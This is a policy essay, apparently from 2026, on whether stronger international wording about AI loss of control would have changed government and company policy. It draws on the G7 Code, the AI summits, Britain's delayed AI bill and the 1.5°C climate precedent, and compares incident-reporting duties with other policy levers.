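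Stronger wording would more likely have mattered in Japan, because officials there regard the Hiroshima process as their own achievement and had more reason than most to use its wording in domestic documents. If the Code had included a blunt sentence about loss of control, the institute might have added the topic to its evaluation guide, although the guide's advice would still have been voluntary.

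Companies might have responded a little to stronger wording. Under the Seoul commitments, their risk thresholds were supposed to align with relevant international agreements, so Meta would have found it more awkward to leave loss of control out of its framework if the G7 had named it. But a law can probably do more, since Microsoft added loss of control to its framework only after the EU's Code of Practice had given developers a legal reason to address it.

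The idea that a signed warning gives officials grounds to act is harder to test, because officials' conversations are mostly private. Burnham, however, explained where his own warning came from. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), the record of a hearing before senior MPs, he quoted a letter, received the day before, in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also credited recent conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Unlike a sentence adopted in 2019 or 2023, a body that studies a danger full time can send a prime minister a new warning when the evidence changes.

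### Would domestic politics have overridden it?

A second view is that wording mostly reflects what governments already want, so a stronger sentence would have changed little. Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties comes closest to a theoretical defence of this view, and the United States in 2026 is the best example.

President Trump has not denied that AI is dangerous. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September he accepted that some regulation was necessary, but worried about losing America's lead over China and suggested that winning the race would help with the risks. Nine days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

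He returned to the subject on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as saying that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), an AFP report, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) have "globalist" instead of "robust". "Globalist" fits his UN speech better and would leave more room for American rules. But in both versions he went on to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

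A president who thinks this way could accept the imagined sentence in full. If AI might kill on a mass scale, he could conclude that every country should slow down or that the United States must develop it before China does. The warning doesn't favour either conclusion. Trump's first administration helped adopt the OECD Principles in 2019, so in the counterfactual his own government would have endorsed the sentence. It is hard to see why that would have restrained him seven years later, given that the Bletchley Declaration did not stop him from revoking President Biden's executive order.

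Events seem to have influenced the British government more than earlier declarations did. Burnham gave his warning three days after an attack on the welfare department's computer systems. He said the attackers had used AI tools, and told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the national cybersecurity centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

This view of politics is right about the American government in 2026, but it is too strong as a general rule. If wording only reflected existing intentions, nine companies would probably not have published safety frameworks in the months after Seoul. Domestic politics also changes, and campaigners and advisers can use an international text to help change it. The imagined sentence fails mainly because it would have given them little to use.

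### Would it have cost signatures?

In the counterfactual, the same governments sign a more strongly worded text. One can object that this is unrealistic, because governments negotiate wording and some might have refused to sign.

The Paris summit of February 2025 is the obvious test, because two important governments, the UK and the US, refused to sign its declaration. The text was mild. Its signatories agreed on making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025). It also covered the digital divide, jobs and the environmental impact of AI.

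Britain said it agreed with much of the statement. But it complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security" (quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The United States gave no official reasons, as Law Gazette noted, but it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry.

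Taken at face value, these reasons count against the idea that strong wording about risk drives governments away. Britain and the United States both did not sign a mildly worded statement. A tougher passage on security would have made it easier for Britain to sign, and the reported American objections were not about descriptions of danger.

Britain's stated reasons may not have been its real ones, though. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. A British industry group welcomed the refusal partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration, but if it was, stronger wording about catastrophe would not have changed its decision.

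The number of signatures is also weak evidence of whether wording mattered. CSIS counts 61 for Paris, which had the mildest text, 29 for Bletchley and 11 for Seoul, but France invited far more countries. Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people representing 30 countries, and nearly all of those countries accepted the word "catastrophic", including the United States and China. Weak wording can also make a text unpopular. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was so vague.

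The imagined sentence warning of mass deaths would probably have lost the most support at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted its 2024 resolution by consensus, and many developing countries care more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. Some might have seen the warning as a pretext for keeping the technology from them. This is speculation, but it suggests the sentence would have been easier to add to the G7's Code than to the UN texts.

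By late 2026, the United States was the country most likely to object to such a sentence, for reasons beyond its content. On the day Trump spoke in Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump was hostile to international control of American companies. There is little sign that descriptions of danger provoked this hostility, since he described some danger himself.

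### Does an international text let governments put off a law?

More worryingly, a strong declaration might become a substitute for legislation. Csernatoni argued in 2024 that summits risk becoming a spectacle in which symbolic gestures "obscure the pressing need" for enforceable rules. That criticism applies to weak declarations too, but a text that warns of mass deaths looks more like action than one that welcomes innovation, so it might give governments a better excuse not to legislate.

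Britain is the natural place to look for this effect because it hosted the summit with the strongest warning and three years later still has no AI law. In July 2024 the government said it would seek legislation for the most powerful models. In December 2025 an MP was still asking ministers to commit to a bill, give a timeline, and say whether the bill would require companies to have models evaluated before release (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

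Ministers remained noncommittal through the autumn of 2026. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to a Commons committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a written answer that month, published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another minister described British policy as regulating most AI systems "at the point of use by our existing regulators". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

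Burnham then gave the delay a new justification. When MPs asked on 30 November whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

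- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The disagreement within government better explains why Britain had no AI law before November 2026, since Burnham proposed the Compact too late for it to be the cause. But the Compact does give ministers a respectable reason to wait at least another year. Business Quarter reports that there is still no timetable for a bill, although a parliamentary human rights committee called for comprehensive legislation in September.

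There is a reasonable argument for Burnham's order of events, since most of the largest AI developers are foreign and would find one set of standards easier to follow than twenty. But California passed SB 53 without waiting for common standards, and Parliament could amend a British law later to match an agreement. Britain also has international principles on AI already, from the OECD in 2019 and from its own summit in 2023. If a bill needed agreed principles first, ministers could have started drafting some time ago.

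A stronger Bletchley text would probably not have prevented the delay. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a Commons report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published twelve days before Burnham's appearance, identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach. Britain lacks, for example, defined harms and acceptable risks, statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous activity. A sentence about AI escaping human control would have filled none of these gaps, though it might have helped the committee argue that they were urgent.

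### How 1.5°C reached British law

The best precedent for a short international phrase changing national law comes from climate policy. Small island states had campaigned for years for a limit on global warming below the 2°C that most large economies had accepted. In December 2015 they won a phrase in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, where countries agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue "efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C".

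This wording expresses a fairly weak obligation, and G20 governments tend to keep promises better when the verbs are firmer. At first the wording changed little in Britain. The Climate Change Act 2008 required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 80 percent below 1990 levels by 2050. In March 2016 a minister told Parliament that Britain would need to put the Paris goal of net zero emissions into law. But that October the Committee on Climate Change, the government's adviser, recommended against setting a new target yet.

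The governments at Paris had also invited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, to report in 2018 on warming of 1.5°C and on how emissions would have to fall to stay within it. In its report that October, the panel projected that 70 to 90 percent of coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99 percent at 2°C. To keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would need to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050, about twenty years earlier than for 2°C.

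A week later, ministers asked the Committee on Climate Change for new advice. In May 2019 it recommended net zero emissions of all greenhouse gases by 2050. It estimated the annual cost in 2050 at 1 to 2 percent of national income, the same range Parliament had accepted for the old target in 2008. In June, Parliament approved an order that replaced "80%" in the Act with "100%".

The 2008 Act made this unusually easy. It let ministers change the percentage if there had been significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy, provided they first obtained the independent Committee's advice. The Paris Agreement was a development in international law, and the IPCC's report was one in climate science.

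Other causes also mattered. Large climate protests took place in London that April, and Prime Minister Theresa May was about to leave office and wanted a legacy. Sweden had legislated for net zero by 2045 in June 2017, more than a year before the report, so a willing government did not need the report to act. Britain might well have tightened its target eventually. But the documents show a clear chain from the phrase to the report, then to the request for advice, and then to the new law. Few AI cases come as close to showing that a text made a difference.

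The precedent is also relevant to the fear that strong wording provokes resistance. At the UN climate talks in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait objected to language welcoming the findings of an IPCC report. Their objection weakened the text, but Britain still used the report six months later.

People who want stronger AI wording can take some encouragement from this, but the 1.5°C phrase had advantages that the imagined sentence would lack. It was in a treaty, although the invitation to the IPCC was in an accompanying decision with much less legal force. It also contained a number, which scientists could turn into a limit on emissions and then into a date, because warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Nobody can yet turn "could escape human control" into a limit on computing power or a date by which developers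 must stop.

Governments applied part of the method to AI when they backed an international scientific report at Bletchley. But they asked the scientists to assess the evidence without asking them for a limit, so California's legislators got a description of the danger from the report but no threshold.

### A word, a number, a study or a deadline

We should compare the imagined sentence with other changes of about the same length. Suppose the G7 governments had made one more edit to the Hiroshima Code in October 2023 and had all still agreed to it.

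Adding the word "catastrophic" would probably have had the least effect. It might have appeared in a recital, a preamble or a Japanese guide, but drafters would still have had to define a catastrophe themselves, as California's drafters did.

Legislators would have been more likely to adopt a threshold than stronger wording about catastrophe, because they have to state which models a law covers. If the G7 had set a threshold for computing power, the EU and California might have covered the same models instead of setting limits that differ by a factor of ten. That would have saved companies some trouble, but both governments were already moving towards rules for powerful models. The threshold would also have become outdated as developers learned to get more from each unit of computing power.

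A commissioned assessment could have influenced governments that had not yet decided what to do, as the IPCC's report did. Governments would have needed to ask a sharper question than they did at Bletchley. For example, they could have asked which test results should lead a developer to stop training a model, and set a date for the answer. The assessment would have had most effect in a country with an official adviser obliged to respond to it. No country seems to have had an AI equivalent of Britain's climate committee, with a legal target to review. The assessment could have had a large effect, but only if governments had first created such institutions.

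A reporting duty is the most likely of the four to have changed policy within a few years. The best evidence for this judgement is how companies responded to the Seoul deadline. The Code's fourth action asks developers only to "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents. The G7 could have asked them to report serious incidents to a named public authority within 15 days, the period California later chose. Outsiders could have counted the reports, and each government would have needed an office to receive them, which would have given ministers a practical reason to expand an institute's mandate or write a law.

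Companies could have defined "serious" narrowly, and some would have ignored the request, as Mistral and Zhipu ignored that deadline. Seoul is only one case, and expected regulation may partly explain it. But legislators with very different views of AI have accepted reporting duties. California, New York and the EU all require developers to report serious incidents. The British government still has no AI bill, but the Prime Minister's Office says a cybersecurity bill it is taking through Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

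The Manchester Compact may be a better test than any past text. Burnham's second guardrail calls for quick reporting of incidents but doesn't specify a deadline or who should receive the reports. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If those standards included a deadline and named an authority, other governments would have something specific to adopt or refuse, however strongly the Compact ends up describing the danger.
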